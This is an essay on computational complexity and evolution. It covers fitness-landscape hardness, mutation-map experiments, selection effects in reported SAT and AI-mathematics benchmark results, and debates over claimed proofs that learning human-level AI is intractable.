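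### Landscapes without misleading peaks

*Complexity of evolutionary equilibria in static fitness landscapes* (Artem Kaznatcheev, 2013) notes that Valiant's model is in a language unfamiliar to biologists, and instead studies the fitness landscapes that biologists already used.

The important feature of these landscapes is epistasis, which the cancer review *The Evolution of Fitness Landscapes* describes as the dependence of a mutation's effect on the rest of the genome. In sign epistasis, a mutation is helpful with one version of another gene and harmful with another. If two mutations are each harmful alone but helpful together, this is reciprocal sign epistasis, and a population has to cross a valley of lower fitness to get both. A landscape can have several peaks only if it contains reciprocal sign epistasis.

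Biologists traditionally worried that a population would get stuck on a low peak, and took for granted that it would reach some peak quickly. A landscape with a single peak then seems easy. The following path shows why it need not be. It goes through all eight genotypes of three genes with two versions each, in order of increasing fitness:

```
000 → 100 → 110 → 010 → 011 → 111 → 101 → 001
```

The only peak is 001, which is one mutation away from the start, but a population that follows the path takes seven steps to reach it. With $d$ genes, the same pattern produces a path through all $2^d$ genotypes. Victor Klee and George Minty devised this pattern in 1972 as a worst case for the simplex method.

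A population in which the fittest mutant always wins would go directly from 000 to 001. In a 2019 article in *Genetics*, Kaznatcheev constructed more elaborate landscapes where such a population also takes exponentially many steps, and others where the same happens when any beneficial mutation may win. Neither kind has reciprocal sign epistasis, so every genotype has an uphill path to the single peak with no more steps than there are genes. The population doesn't find this path because selection responds only to the immediate effect of each mutation.

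Landscapes with many peaks can be harder still. In the NK model, the fitness contribution of each of $N$ genes depends on that gene and $K$ others. Kaznatcheev's 2013 paper shows that, even for $K = 2$, no evolutionary dynamics reaches a local peak quickly on all such landscapes, unless every problem in a class called PLS has a fast algorithm. PLS contains problems of finding a local optimum, not necessarily the best one, and most researchers think that some of them have no fast algorithm. The result covers any process that a computer can simulate efficiently, including evolution with recombination or occasional harmful steps. Because it is a worst-case theorem, it does not establish whether the hard landscapes occur in nature.

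According to the University of Oxford's *New research using theoretical computer science to understand evolution*, Kaznatcheev concludes that computational complexity can be an ultimate constraint on evolution and so make it open-ended. On a hard landscape, a population in a constant environment could keep improving indefinitely. *The computational complexity of progress*, a forum post, interprets him as claiming that evolution can never reach some features on planetary timescales. But his theorems are about fitness peaks, and a population far below a peak may still have eyes and efficient enzymes.

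Kaznatcheev's argument undermines one way of using evolution to support the structure argument. If populations usually sit at fitness peaks, evolution has solved many local optimization problems, so those problems must have been easy for it. If they don't, evolution's success shows only that improvements were available, which is a much weaker condition.

### Sparse interactions

Most genes may interact with only a few others. This kind of locality makes some physical problems easy, so it might also make fitness landscapes easy to climb. Researchers study this by drawing the genes as a network, linking those that affect each other's contribution to fitness, and measuring how sparse the network is.

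One measure is pathwidth. It comes from arranging the genes in a row of overlapping groups, so that every interaction falls inside some group and each gene appears only in consecutive groups. The pathwidth is the size of the largest group in the best such arrangement, minus one. A simple chain has pathwidth 1. Kaznatcheev and Volgering (2026), in *All ascents exponential from valued constraint graphs of pathwidth three*, review earlier results and add the last row of this table:

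| Interaction network | Climbs to a peak |
|---|---|
| A tree, which has no loops | Every climb has at most $d(d+1)/2$ steps for $d$ genes |
| Pathwidth 2, at most three links per gene | Some climbs are exponentially long, even if the fittest mutant always wins |
| Pathwidth 3 | From a certain start, every climb is exponentially long |

For 100 genes that interact as a tree, no climb can be longer than 5,050 steps. In some wider networks, a climb that always moves to the fittest mutant can take exponentially many steps. Cohen, Cooper and colleagues (2019) first proved this for a network of width 7 in *Steepest ascent can be exponential in bounded treewidth problems*, and later papers lowered the width to 4 and then to 2.

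Kaznatcheev and Volgering's landscape is a row of modules with eight genes each. When the last module changes from one state to another, it makes four steps, waits for the modules before it to complete an entire run, makes four more steps, waits for them to run back, and finishes with two steps. The number of steps for $m$ modules is therefore

$$T_m = 2\,T_{m-1} + 10 = 10\,(2^m - 1)$$

Only one mutation is beneficial at each point, so it makes no difference how a population selects among beneficial mutations. With 50 modules (400 genes), the climb takes about $10^{16}$ steps.

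A computer can find the highest peak of the same landscape by going along the row of groups, much as a program can go row by row through a grid of Rydberg atoms. Each group has at most four genes and thus at most 16 combinations, so the whole search takes a few thousand steps. The landscape is very hard for an algorithm that only climbs without using the row structure.

The number of interactions per gene also affects how hard it is to reach a local optimum. In Max-Cut, the aim is to divide the nodes of a weighted network into two sides so that the links between the sides have the largest total weight. If no node has more than three links, every climb is short. If nodes can have five links, finding any local optimum is as hard as any problem in PLS. With at most four links, some climbs are exponentially long, but researchers don't know whether a faster algorithm exists.

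Real populations could not follow Kaznatcheev and Volgering's climb to its end. Each step raises fitness, so the number of steps can't exceed the total gain divided by the smallest gain. In their landscape with 50 modules, some interactions are about $10^{18}$ times as strong as the smallest gains. Chance outweighs selection when an advantage is much smaller than one divided by the population size. If selection in a population of a billion bacteria can act on advantages as small as about $10^{-9}$, and the fittest possible genotype reproduces ten times as fast as the first one, then at most about $\ln(10)/10^{-9}$, or 2.3 billion, beneficial mutations can take over one after another. This limit is much lower than $10^{16}$, but adaptation could still continue for longer than anyone could observe it.

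### Lenski's bacteria

The best data on whether adaptation eventually stops come from an experiment that Richard Lenski began in 1988 with 12 populations of the bacterium *E. coli* descended from the same ancestor. Every day, researchers transfer 1% of each culture to a fresh solution containing a little glucose, and the bacteria go through about 6.6 generations before the glucose runs out. Researchers freeze a sample every 500 generations. To measure fitness, they thaw old samples and let them compete with bacteria from later generations. The experiment has run for more than 80,000 generations.

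In 2013 Michael Wiser, Noah Ribeck and Lenski compared two curves for the first 50,000 generations. One levels off at a maximum fitness. The other is a power law,

$$w(t) = (1 + bt)^a, \qquad a \approx 0.095, \quad b \approx 0.005$$

where $w$ is the growth rate relative to the ancestor and $t$ the number of generations. The power law fitted better. When they fitted both curves to the first 20,000 generations only, it also predicted the later measurements accurately, whereas the curve with a maximum predicted values that were too low. According to the power law, fitness was about 1.46 after 10,000 generations and 1.70 after 50,000. It has no upper limit, but it grows so slowly that fitness would be only about 4.7 after 2.5 billion generations.

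Kaznatcheev, who cites this experiment, proved that on hard landscapes the advantage of the available mutations can't shrink exponentially fast and must follow something like a power law. The bacteria's fitness gains are consistent with this, but they don't show that the landscape is hard. Wiser and his colleagues derived the same power law from a simple model in which beneficial mutations compete with one another and each one helps less as fitness rises. A genome of 4.6 million DNA letters may also allow thousands of small, independent improvements, which a population could take a very long time to collect even on a perfectly smooth landscape.

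The experiment also produced one major innovation, the ability to use citrate when oxygen is present. *E. coli* normally can't do this, although the flasks contain plenty of citrate. One of the 12 populations evolved the ability after about 31,000 generations. When Zachary Blount, Christina Borland and Lenski restarted evolution from frozen samples of this population, the ability evolved again only in samples from after about generation 20,000, evidently because earlier mutations had made it possible. The decisive step was a duplication that placed a copy of an existing transport gene next to a DNA switch that is active when oxygen is present. This resembles Chatterjee and colleagues' regeneration process, in which duplication produces a starting point close to a new function. The other 11 populations have shown no sign of the ability, so the same search can succeed or fail depending on what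 happened earlier.

### Maps of single genes

Researchers can also test whether real landscapes are hard by building every combination of a few mutations and measuring each one. *Model genotype–phenotype mappings and the algorithmic structure of evolution* reports that by 2014 researchers had published fewer than 20 such maps, with at most eight mutations each. On average these landscapes were substantially rugged, but less so than random ones.

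In a well-known 2006 study, Daniel Weinreich and colleagues examined five mutations that together make *E. coli* about 100,000 times more resistant to an antibiotic. The mutations can occur in 120 different orders, but resistance rises at every step in only 18 of them, so evolution can reach the resistant form, but only by a few of the possible routes. *Bioengineering hybrid artificial life* attributes the blocked routes to sign epistasis.

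Ruggedness can also depend on the environment. Das, Direito and colleagues (2020), in *Predictable properties of fitness landscapes induced by adaptational tradeoffs*, measured how *E. coli* strains grow at different doses of an antibiotic and built a model from the results. Mutations that help at high doses often slow growth when there is no antibiotic. In the model, the landscape is nearly smooth at low and high doses and very rugged at intermediate doses, where the benefits and drawbacks of resistance are similar in size. Even then, uphill paths lead from the original strain to every peak.

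The largest complete map of this type appeared in 2023. Andrei Papkou, Andreas Wagner and two colleagues edited nine neighbouring DNA letters in an *E. coli* gene for an enzyme that the antibiotic trimethoprim attacks. They measured how well bacteria with nearly every one of the $4^9 = 262{,}144$ possible variants grew in the presence of trimethoprim. The landscape is rugged, with 514 peaks, but it would have about 9,400 if fitness were random, because each variant would have a 1 in 28 chance of being fitter than all 27 of its neighbours. Many uphill paths lead to the highest peaks, and populations starting from the same variant can end on different ones. Papkou and his colleagues suggested that, if other landscapes are similar, researchers may have to reconsider how complex optimization on realistic landscapes is.

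This is direct evidence for step 3 of the structure argument, because a real landscape was much easier to climb than a random one of the same size. But the landscape covers only 9 of the gene's 480 letters, which encode three neighbouring amino acids in an enzyme of 159. The researchers also chose a part of the enzyme where mutations were already known to cause resistance, so evolution was likely to succeed there. And a landscape with nine positions can't show whether climbs become exponentially long as the number of positions grows. A complete map of 20 positions would need about $10^{12}$ variants, four million times as many.

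## Selection effects: which problems get noticed, solved and reported

Papkou and his colleagues chose a site where evolution was likely to succeed. This produces a selection effect, a bias that arises when the property someone wants to measure influences which cases they see. Much of the evidence for the structure argument may have this bias, because people mostly hear about instances that somebody managed to solve.

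### How easy problems come to dominate the record

People tend to attempt problems they expect to solve, and AI systems have made it easier to look for such problems. In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao says current models are very good at searching big lists for problems that are easy to solve. Many of those lists come from Paul Erdős, who posed more than a thousand mathematical problems. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) reports that many of the Erdős problems AI has solved were obscure and needed only straightforward changes to well-known techniques, though a few were famous.

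Engineers prefer designs they can check, so a designer who can't verify a circuit may simplify it, and the hard formula never enters anyone's collection. Other users keep the problem but write it differently, as Swift programmers do when they split a line that the compiler can't handle. A commenter on the blog Computational Complexity explains how this affects SAT. Small formulas that SAT solvers fail on are easy to construct, but solver developers ignore them because they don't occur in industry. People who translate industrial problems into formulas avoid the patterns that solvers handle badly, which gives developers even less reason to care about them.

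Failures also go unpublished. Another commenter there writes that SAT solvers frequently fail in practice, but that people rarely publish this because failure isn't news and its cause is hard to pin down. Tao's *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) makes the same complaint about AI in mathematics, where "successes are announced and failures are not". Adamczewski and Bloom call the announced solutions "a numerator without a denominator". The number of attempts and the amount of computation and human help often stay secret too.

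Some reported successes are also overstated. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. The model had found existing papers that Bloom, who keeps the standard list of these problems, didn't know about (SiliconANGLE, 2026). He had listed the problems as open because he knew of no solution, and they turned out to be easy for anyone who found the right paper.

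Not reporting failures distorts the record but doesn't change which instances agents meet. Simplifying a design does, so it brings step 4 of the structure argument, that agents meet only easy instances, closer to being true. But the designer may have had to accept a slower or larger circuit, in which case computational hardness still limited her.

### The opposite filter, with numbers

Once a reliable method exists, people tend to stop thinking of a task as a problem. Sorting a list is now a single command, and finding the cheapest network for a phone company is a textbook exercise. Lists of open problems keep the ones no one has managed to solve, so someone who judges by such a list will overestimate how hard problems usually are.

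An invented example shows how strong the two effects can be. Suppose 300 of 1,000 types of problem are easy, and people solve and report 90% of the easy types and 5% of the hard ones.

| | Easy | Hard | Share that is easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All types | 300 | 700 | 30% |
| Reported as solved | 270 | 35 | 89% |
| Everything else | 30 | 665 | 4% |

A reader would conclude from the success stories that almost nine in ten types of problem are easy, but from the list of open problems that about one in 23 are.

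The calculation works for any starting point. An easy type is 18 times as likely as a hard one to appear among the successes, because $0.90/0.05 = 18$, so

$$\frac{\text{easy successes}}{\text{hard successes}} = 18 \cdot \frac{\text{easy types}}{\text{hard types}}$$

If only 100 of the 1,000 types were easy, 90 of the 135 reported successes, or 67%, would still be easy. Anyone who knew the factor of 18 could correct for it, but estimating it requires a count of the failures, which people don't publish.

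The example doesn't show that real problems are mostly hard. It also counts every type once, although some types come up far more often than others. If a company solves the same easy type of formula every night and a hard one once a year, most of its instances are easy, whatever share of the types is easy.

### Barak's question

In 2015 the cryptographer Boaz Barak published *Is computational hardness the rule or the exception?* on the blog Windows on Theory. Cryptographers presume that a problem is hard if it has no obvious algorithm, and they are right more often than not. People in most other fields presume the reverse, and some users of SAT solvers call SAT easy even though it is NP-hard.

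Barak suggested that both sides are right about the instances they see. Cryptographers design theirs to be hard. Verification engineers check systems that somebody designed to be correct, and that a person could perhaps have checked with a lot of effort, so it is less surprising that a program can imitate the reasoning. He wrote that machine learning is mostly about tasks that humans already succeed in, so an efficient method must exist. AlphaFold doesn't fit that description well, since people can't work out a protein's shape from its sequence, though cells fold proteins all the time.

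His example from economics concerns Nash equilibria, in which nobody can gain by changing only their own behaviour. Finding one is hard in the worst case, yet economists point out that shops have milk on their shelves. Barak replied that society may choose rules that keep equilibria easy to reach, such as a fixed price for milk instead of a complicated contract. One commenter doubted that the price is an equilibrium, and thought that a consultant who could improve it would cost more than the improvement was worth. The same commenter saw a large selection effect in the whole question, because people work on problems at the current limit of what can be solved and ignore those that are much easier or much harder.

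Sanjeev Arora, another complexity theorist, answered that his field had learned too much from cryptography. He suspected that cryptographic hardness needs discrete objects, such as whole numbers or bits, whereas "real life is real-valued". Finding a hidden parity function from examples, some of them wrongly labelled, seems to be hard. He considered linear regression, which fits a straight line or plane to noisy data, the real-valued version of this problem, and it is easy. He granted that some real-valued problems are hard, but suggested they may be hard mainly in ranges where a solution would be of little use.

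Barak gave a possible counterexample, tensor decomposition. The task is to split a three-dimensional table of numbers, with $n$ entries along each side, into a sum of simple tables. The original table determines the decomposition for up to roughly $n^2$ simple tables, but he knew of no efficient algorithm for finding it when there are about $n^{1.6}$. Arora wondered whether anyone needs that many. To test this, someone would have to decide which ranges are useful without considering which ones existing methods can handle. Otherwise, researchers may call a range useless because they have learned not to try it.

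Barak also had a reason to think that hardness is normal, since counting arguments suggest that a generic problem should be hard. He cited a conjecture by the mathematician Timothy Gowers about scrambling a string of bits by repeatedly picking three at random and applying a random rule to them. Anyone who knows the steps can undo them one at a time. But Gowers conjectured that, after polynomially many steps, no fast program without that knowledge can tell the result from a truly random function. If he is right, a random process can produce hard instances without a clever designer.

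### How researchers choose test problems

In *Testing Heuristics*, Hooker (1995) argues that collections of test instances favor problems that existing algorithms can solve. A test problem usually first appears in a paper that presents a new algorithm, and journals would not have published the paper if the algorithm had done badly on most of its problems. Once a collection becomes standard, researchers judge new algorithms by it, so a method that does well only on other problems looks like a failure. Over time, algorithms also become adapted to the problems in the collection.

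Hooker recommended controlled experiments instead of races between programs. An experimenter would generate sets of problems that differ in one characteristic at a time, such as size or a particular structure, and measure the effect of each. He describes a study of why some SAT programs choose their next variable better than others. One theory was that good choices leave formulas that are more likely to be satisfiable, and another was that they leave simpler formulas. Experiments refuted the first theory's predictions and agreed with the second's. He warned that structures found in practical problems may almost never occur in random ones, so experimenters have to put them in deliberately.

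Organisers of SAT solver competitions greatly influence the results by choosing the formulas. In 2009 they wanted the industrial formulas to be 10% easy, 40% medium and 50% hard, as rated by the performance of two 2007 winners and MiniSat, a widely used solver. SAT Competition also records that some solvers handled nearly all the large random 3-SAT formulas in the first stage that year, so the organisers added larger ones for the second. This is the opposite filter, since formulas that solvers had mastered were no longer useful.

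According to SAT Competition's *Benchmarks*, each team in the 2026 main contest had to submit 20 new formulas. At least ten had to be too hard for MiniSat to solve in a minute but solvable by the team's own solver within an hour. This rule removes many trivial formulas and limits the share that are too hard to solve.

*The Results of SAT Competition 2025* (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best single-processor program solved 327 of 400 formulas, or 82%. The set included 62 formulas whose answer the organisers didn't know. Because of how people choose the formulas, the 82% is not an estimate of how often solvers succeed in industry, where the rate could be higher or lower. Memory is also a filter, since several runs crashed on huge formulas and the organisers raised the possibility of limiting formula size in future.

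Other organisers try to avoid filtering by difficulty. The related Pseudo-Boolean Competition draws instances at random from each application area and takes at most 5% from any one submitter (*Benchmarks selection*, 2025). Submitters still decide which instances enter the pool.

Kate Smith-Miles and her colleagues developed instance-space analysis to find what a collection of test instances lacks. They describe each instance by measurable features, such as the density of links in a network, and place all the instances on a two-dimensional map. They then mark the regions where each algorithm does well and generate new instances to fill the empty regions. This can reveal that an algorithm's good record comes from only one part of the map. But the map depends on which features the researchers chose, and it can't show how often instances like the new ones come up in practice.

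### Problems with known answers

Test problems with known answers are a selected group, because somebody was able to solve each of them. Two sets of mathematical problems from the research institute Epoch AI suggest how much this selection may matter. Mathematical proof is a reasonable test case for the structure argument because a computer can check a formal proof quickly, which puts the search for a proof of limited length in NP.

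The first set is Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), which has 43 very difficult problems written by mathematicians who know the answers. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model released in September 2026, scored 97.6%, or 40 of the 41 problems that Epoch keeps private. The other set is FrontierMath Erdős, for which Bloom picked 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026. In the official run, Astra settled two and four other models settled none.

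It is tempting to conclude that AI solves nearly everything people have solved and almost nothing else. But the two tests differ in several ways:

| | Tier 4 | FrontierMath Erdős |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of the problems | Written for the test | Open problems, chosen for difficulty and interest |
| What the model must submit | A final answer, such as a number | A complete formal proof or disproof |
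| Limit per problem | 1 million tokens (pieces of text) | $300 and 72 hours |
| Astra's score | 97.6% | 3% |

Writing the formal proof can take a lot of work. An OpenAI model solved another Erdős problem in 18 pages of ordinary mathematical language, but a later formal version took 1.2 million lines of code, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Much of that code proves a known theorem missing from the software's library. A model might therefore find a correct argument but score nothing because it can't formalize it.

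There is also reason for some caution about the Tier 4 score. OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath, and Epoch AI discloses in *FrontierMath Tier 4* that OpenAI had access to 28 of the 48 problems in the original Tier 4 set, with their solutions. In June 2026 Epoch corrected 12 Tier 4 problems and removed seven.

Another experiment, First Proof, comes between the two. Working mathematicians contributed ten research problems that they had solved but never posted online, and expert referees graded proofs written in ordinary language. For seven of the ten problems, at least one of four AI systems received a passing grade. This fits the idea that a problem with a known short proof is much easier than an open one, although First Proof also made success easier by not requiring formal proofs and by counting the best result from the four systems.

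Bloom's preference for difficult problems can't fully explain the low score on open ones. Adamczewski and Bloom cite an earlier project that ran an AI system on all 353 Erdős statements then available in formal language, regardless of difficulty, and settled nine of them (2.5%).

The result of two successes in 68 attempts also depends on the budget. Epoch made further attempts with Astra, often with more money, and settled five of the 68 at a total cost of over $220,000. It tried 56 of the remaining 63 between two and five times without success. But by 29 October 2026, people and AI systems together had solved 17 of the 68, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from a single OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs. At least 12 of the problems that Astra failed to solve in Epoch's tests could therefore be solved by another method or with more effort.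 Unless OpenAI also reveals what its model failed to solve, its success rate cannot be calculated from the 700 proofs.

Epoch can exclude solved problems when it tests models that may have seen the solutions in training. This would gradually reduce the benchmark to the problems that have gone unsolved longest, so later models could score lower without being worse at mathematics.

### Evolution and the observers it produced

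Evolution's success on Earth may be subject to an unavoidable selection effect, because only planets where evolution produced intelligent beings have anyone to ask how hard that was. In an infinite universe, even a very improbable search succeeds somewhere. *Computation complexity of AGI design*, a forum post, uses this reasoning to argue that designing a mind may be intractable even though evolution produced one.

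Suppose intelligent life arises either on half of all suitable planets or on one in $10^{20}$. If the universe contains $10^{30}$ suitable planets, there are observers on either hypothesis, and all of them live where evolution succeeded, so its success on Earth gives us no reason to prefer one hypothesis. If there are only $10^{10}$ suitable planets, the second hypothesis makes it very unlikely that anyone exists, so the existence of observers strongly favours the first. Some philosophers also hold that, other things being equal, one should prefer hypotheses on which more observers exist. On that view, the first hypothesis is favoured by a factor of $5 \times 10^{19}$ even in the larger universe. How strongly evolution's success on Earth supports the first hypothesis therefore depends on the size of the universe and on a disputed rule of reasoning.

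The timing of evolution offers a weak check. Suppose a necessary step would take 100 billion years on average, but a planet stays habitable for only 5 billion. In the rare cases where the step happens in time, it is about equally likely at any point in those 5 billion years. Several such steps would be spread roughly evenly, and four of them would leave an average of a billion years after the last. This fits the post's estimate that Earth will lose its oceans in 1.1 billion years. But other numbers of steps would fit nearly as well, and there is only one planet to compare.

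The post places a hard step between chimpanzees and humans. A commenter objected that chimpanzees already solve problems and seem self-aware. The post's author later called its treatment of observers "unforgivably oversimplified" and referred readers to a paper by Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom.

This selection effect applies only to steps that were necessary for observers to exist. Eyes evolved independently many times, and insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats each evolved powered flight, which intelligent life doesn't seem to require. Lenski's bacteria adapted in flasks, where nobody's existence depended on the result. These cases are better evidence that evolution's searches are often easy than the ribosome, which Yudkowsky cited. All known life inherited the ribosome from common ancestors, so it may have arisen only once, and observers on Earth could not exist without it.

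## Claimed proofs that human-level AI is computationally intractable

Evolution's success may be a poor guide to how hard it is to produce a mind, because nobody exists to consider the question in places where evolution failed. Some researchers claim to have proved that producing a mind by training a program on examples of human behaviour is intractable. The best-known proof is in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024). The proof uses almost no facts about people, so it works only if one can ignore the structure of human data.

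### The AI-by-Learning problem

Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under much better conditions than any real engineer. Ingenia can draw error-free random examples of human behaviour from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ and may use any learning method, including ones not yet invented. Each example pairs a situation $s$, a string of $n$ bits, with something a person might do in it. Let $B$ be the set of all possible behaviours and $B_s$ the set of those that people might show in situation $s$.

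The task, called AI-by-Learning, is to find a program $A$, no longer than a given limit $K$, that satisfies

$$\Pr_{s \sim \mathcal{D}_n}[A(s) \in B_s] \geq \frac{|B_s|}{|B|} + \epsilon(n)$$

The fraction on the right is the success rate of random guessing. The learning method must find such a program with probability at least $\delta(n)$. Both $\epsilon(n)$ and $\delta(n)$ may shrink as situations get longer, but no faster than $1/n^d$ for some constant $d$.

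This is a very weak requirement. Suppose that $n = 100$, there are two possible behaviours, and people only show one of them in a given situation. With $\epsilon = 1/n^2$ and $\delta = 1/n$, the program has to be right in 50.01% of situations, and the method may fail to find such a program in 99 of 100 attempts.

Van Rooij and colleagues assume that cognition is a form of computation, which implies that some program behaves like a person. They also allow for this program to be fast, so any hardness must come from finding it.

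### The reduction from Perfect-vs-Chance

The proof starts from a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance, which Shuichi Hirahara proved to be NP-hard in 2022. Its input is a source of random pairs $(x, y)$, where $x$ has $n$ bits and $y$ has one, together with a number $k$ and a promise that one of two things is true:

- **Perfect:** some fast program of at most $k$ bits always predicts $y$ from $x$.
- **Chance:** no program of at most $k$ bits, however slow, predicts $y$ with probability above $1/2 + 1/2^{n^c}$, where $c$ is a constant between 0 and 1.

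The problem is to decide which case holds. For $n = 1000$ and $c = 1/2$, the chance case allows an advantage of only about one in three billion, so the two cases are very different. They are still hard to distinguish, because a perfect program can exist even when there is no fast way to find it, much as a short key can account for a long list of encrypted labels and still be hard to find.

Suppose now that a fast method for AI-by-Learning exists. It would solve Perfect-vs-Chance like this:

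1. Treat each $x$ as a situation and each $y$ as the human behaviour in it, and set $K = k$.
2. Run the learning method many times, which gives many candidate programs.
3. Test each candidate on fresh pairs and keep the most accurate one.
4. Answer "perfect" if it does noticeably better than 50%, and "chance" otherwise.

In the perfect case, each run of the method finds a better-than-chance program with probability at least $\delta$. If $\delta$ is 1%, the chance that 500 runs all fail is below 1%. In the chance case no such program exists, so none can pass the test. Telling an accuracy of 50.01% from one of 50% takes roughly a billion fresh pairs, which is still a polynomial number. A fast method for AI-by-Learning would therefore solve an NP-hard problem quickly. Under the usual assumption that NP-hard problems have no fast randomized algorithms, no such method exists. Van Rooij and colleagues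 call this result the Ingenia theorem.

### What van Rooij and colleagues conclude

"Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science" concludes that creating systems with human-like or human-level cognition is "intrinsically computationally intractable". It argues that any system engineers build in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy", which resembles a mind in casual use but fails rigorous tests. Building one capacity at a time doesn't help, according to the paper, because a fast way to assemble the pieces would also be a fast way to build the whole, which it claims to have ruled out. The paper also rejects "makeism", its term for the view that building cognition is enough to explain it.

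They are partly arguing against the claim that current methods will inevitably lead to human-level AI. They point out that a search is bound to succeed in practice only if someone has a feasible procedure that provably finds what is being sought. This is a fair reply to that claim, but engineers often succeed without a guarantee, as they did with the simplex method.

Van Rooij and colleagues' explanation of existing AI systems is less convincing. They claim that these systems fail to meet even the theorem's low standard, and that critical testing reveals this. But the mistakes found by such tests show only that a system is imperfect. A system misses the theorem's standard only if its accuracy falls to practically the level of random guessing as situations get longer. Language models learn to predict the next word in human-written text far better than chance, and their predictions generally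 improve when they have more of the preceding text. No finite test can refute a theorem about large $n$, but this is not the trend one would expect if the theorem applied to human text.

### The tractable cognition thesis

In 2008 van Rooij defended the thesis that human cognition must be tractable. Brains are finite and people have to act in time, so a theory can't be correct if it implies that understanding a sentence takes exponentially many steps. The thesis helps psychologists, who often propose theories that turn out to be intractable and then have to work out which restriction would make them tractable.

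She also argued that polynomial time is too strict a standard, because the time a problem takes may grow exponentially only with some feature of the input that stays small in practice. If the time is $2^k \cdot n$, for example, an input of size $n = 1000$ with $k = 10$ takes about a million steps. On this view, people reason quickly because the instances they deal with have a particular structure, a small $k$.

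The thesis doesn't contradict the Ingenia theorem. Finding a program that fits given behaviour is an inverse problem, which can be harder than the forward problem of running the program, so human thought could be fast even if the search for a program that imitates it is slow.

### Guerzhoy's objection

The weak point of the proof is step 1 of the reduction, which gives the learning method pairs unrelated to human behaviour. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, pointed out that $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of human behaviour in the informal description but can be any samplable distribution in the proof, where the learning method has to work on all of them. A method that works on human behaviour might fail on Hirahara's artificial pairs, in which case its existence would not contradict the hardness of Perfect-vs-Chance.

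Guerzhoy argues that the proof's mathematics doesn't refer to people, so one could replace "human-level AI" with "classifying the photographs in ImageNet", a large labelled collection, and the proof would still go through. But a neural network learned to classify those photographs well in 2012. ImageNet has a fixed size, while the theorem is about growing inputs, so a defender could reject this example. Guerzhoy's simpler example, learning to tell images of below-average brightness from brighter ones, avoids that objection because the task is easy for images of any size, yet the proof would imply that it is intractable too.

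He argues that the proof establishes only that some functions are fast to compute but infeasible to learn from examples, which theorists have known since the 1980s. He compares the mistake to calling a particular formula hard because SAT is NP-complete, although the formula might be an instance of 2-SAT. The theorem also doesn't show that the real engineer's task is at least as hard as Ingenia's. Perfect data make Ingenia's task easier than the real one, but having to handle arbitrary distributions may make it much harder.

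Guerzhoy concedes that he hasn't shown that learning from human data is tractable, and argues only that nobody has proved it intractable. He says a repaired proof would need a mathematical definition of human-like behaviour and an account of inductive bias, a learning method's built-in preference for some patterns over others. The No Free Lunch theorem implies that no bias helps on all problems, but a suitable one may help greatly on human data.

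A further obstacle to repairing the proof is that NP-hardness can't describe the human distribution alone, for the same reason that it can't describe the folding of one protein. Van Rooij and colleagues assume that some program behaves like a person. A "learning method" that ignores the data and prints this program would immediately solve AI-by-Learning for the human distribution. This is no use to an engineer, because nobody knows the program. But a theorem about human data would have to measure how hard it is for people to discover a method, and complexity classes don't measure that.

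### Whether human behaviour is nearly arbitrary

Guerzhoy's paper appeared in 2026 in the same journal as the Ingenia theorem. As of October 2026, van Rooij and colleagues do not seem to have replied in print. *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence*, by van Rooij and Guest, restated the theorem that year and added that the sun would die before machine learning produced human-level AI, but it did not address Guerzhoy's objection.

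A reply could draw on their 2024 paper, which describes human cognition as domain-general, meaning that people can apply arbitrary beliefs to arbitrary new problems, and notes that a person with pen and paper can in principle carry out any computation. If people can follow any procedure, their behaviour may include distributions as hard to learn as Hirahara's.

Guerzhoy doubts this. People's working memory is small, so they need paper for long procedures. Learning gets easier if the data include what they write down, but if the data leave it out, the problem becomes unnatural, like having to predict messages encrypted with a secret key. The procedures people carry out may also already be written up somewhere, for instance as computer code, where a learner could read them.

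Someone who encrypts messages by hand with a secret key produces behaviour that no fast learner can predict, but other people can't predict it either, so a program doesn't need this ability to reach human level. If the situation includes the key and the instructions, the program only has to follow instructions, and learning that general skill doesn't require breaking any cipher. The appeal to domain generality therefore doesn't defend the theorem successfully, although it explains why human data could be harder to learn from than photographs.

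### If physical processes produced language

Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism in the Language of the Theory of Computation*, sorts sceptical arguments about language models by the kind of limit they claim. Human-level language might be impossible to compute, computable but intractable, tractable but infeasible to learn from data, beyond what the models can represent, or not a computational process at all. He puts the Ingenia theorem among the claims about learning, along with several arguments that at first seem to be about something else. One is the AI researcher Yann LeCun's argument that language models lack a model of the world, which Guerzhoy places there because large enough networks could represent such a model.

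Guerzhoy then uses the physical origin of language to object to some of these arguments. Suppose that the Earth is a physical system, that it produced organisms with human-level language, and that producing such organisms is intractable if P differs from NP. Then either P equals NP, or an exponentially unlikely event happened on Earth, perhaps one we observe only because we are its result. He finds it easier to doubt that P differs from NP than to believe in such an event.

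This argument has force against the view that no feasible physical process could produce language, but less against the Ingenia theorem, which is about learning from samples of behaviour. Evolution had no samples of human conversation to imitate, and it tested organisms in an environment over billions of years. Guerzhoy also leaves out a third option, which his own comparison with 2-SAT suggests. The general problem may be NP-hard while the instance that evolution faced was easy. Someone who accepts this need not give up the belief that P differs from NP, but has accepted the structure argument for this case.

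### Computation per token

A different argument concerns how much computation a language model does before it answers. Language models produce text one token at a time, and Sikka and Sikka (2025), in *Hallucination Stations*, start from the fact that each token takes on the order of $N^2 \cdot d$ operations, where $N$ is the length of the input and $d$ is the size of the model's internal vectors. This amount doesn't depend on how difficult the question is. One small model used the same 109,243,372,873 operations on every 17-token input they gave it.

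They claim that a model must therefore fail if its prompt describes a task that needs more computation than this. As proof, they cite the 1965 time hierarchy theorem, according to which some problems solvable in a given amount of time cannot be solved in substantially less. They extend the claim to AI agents, including those that check other agents' work.

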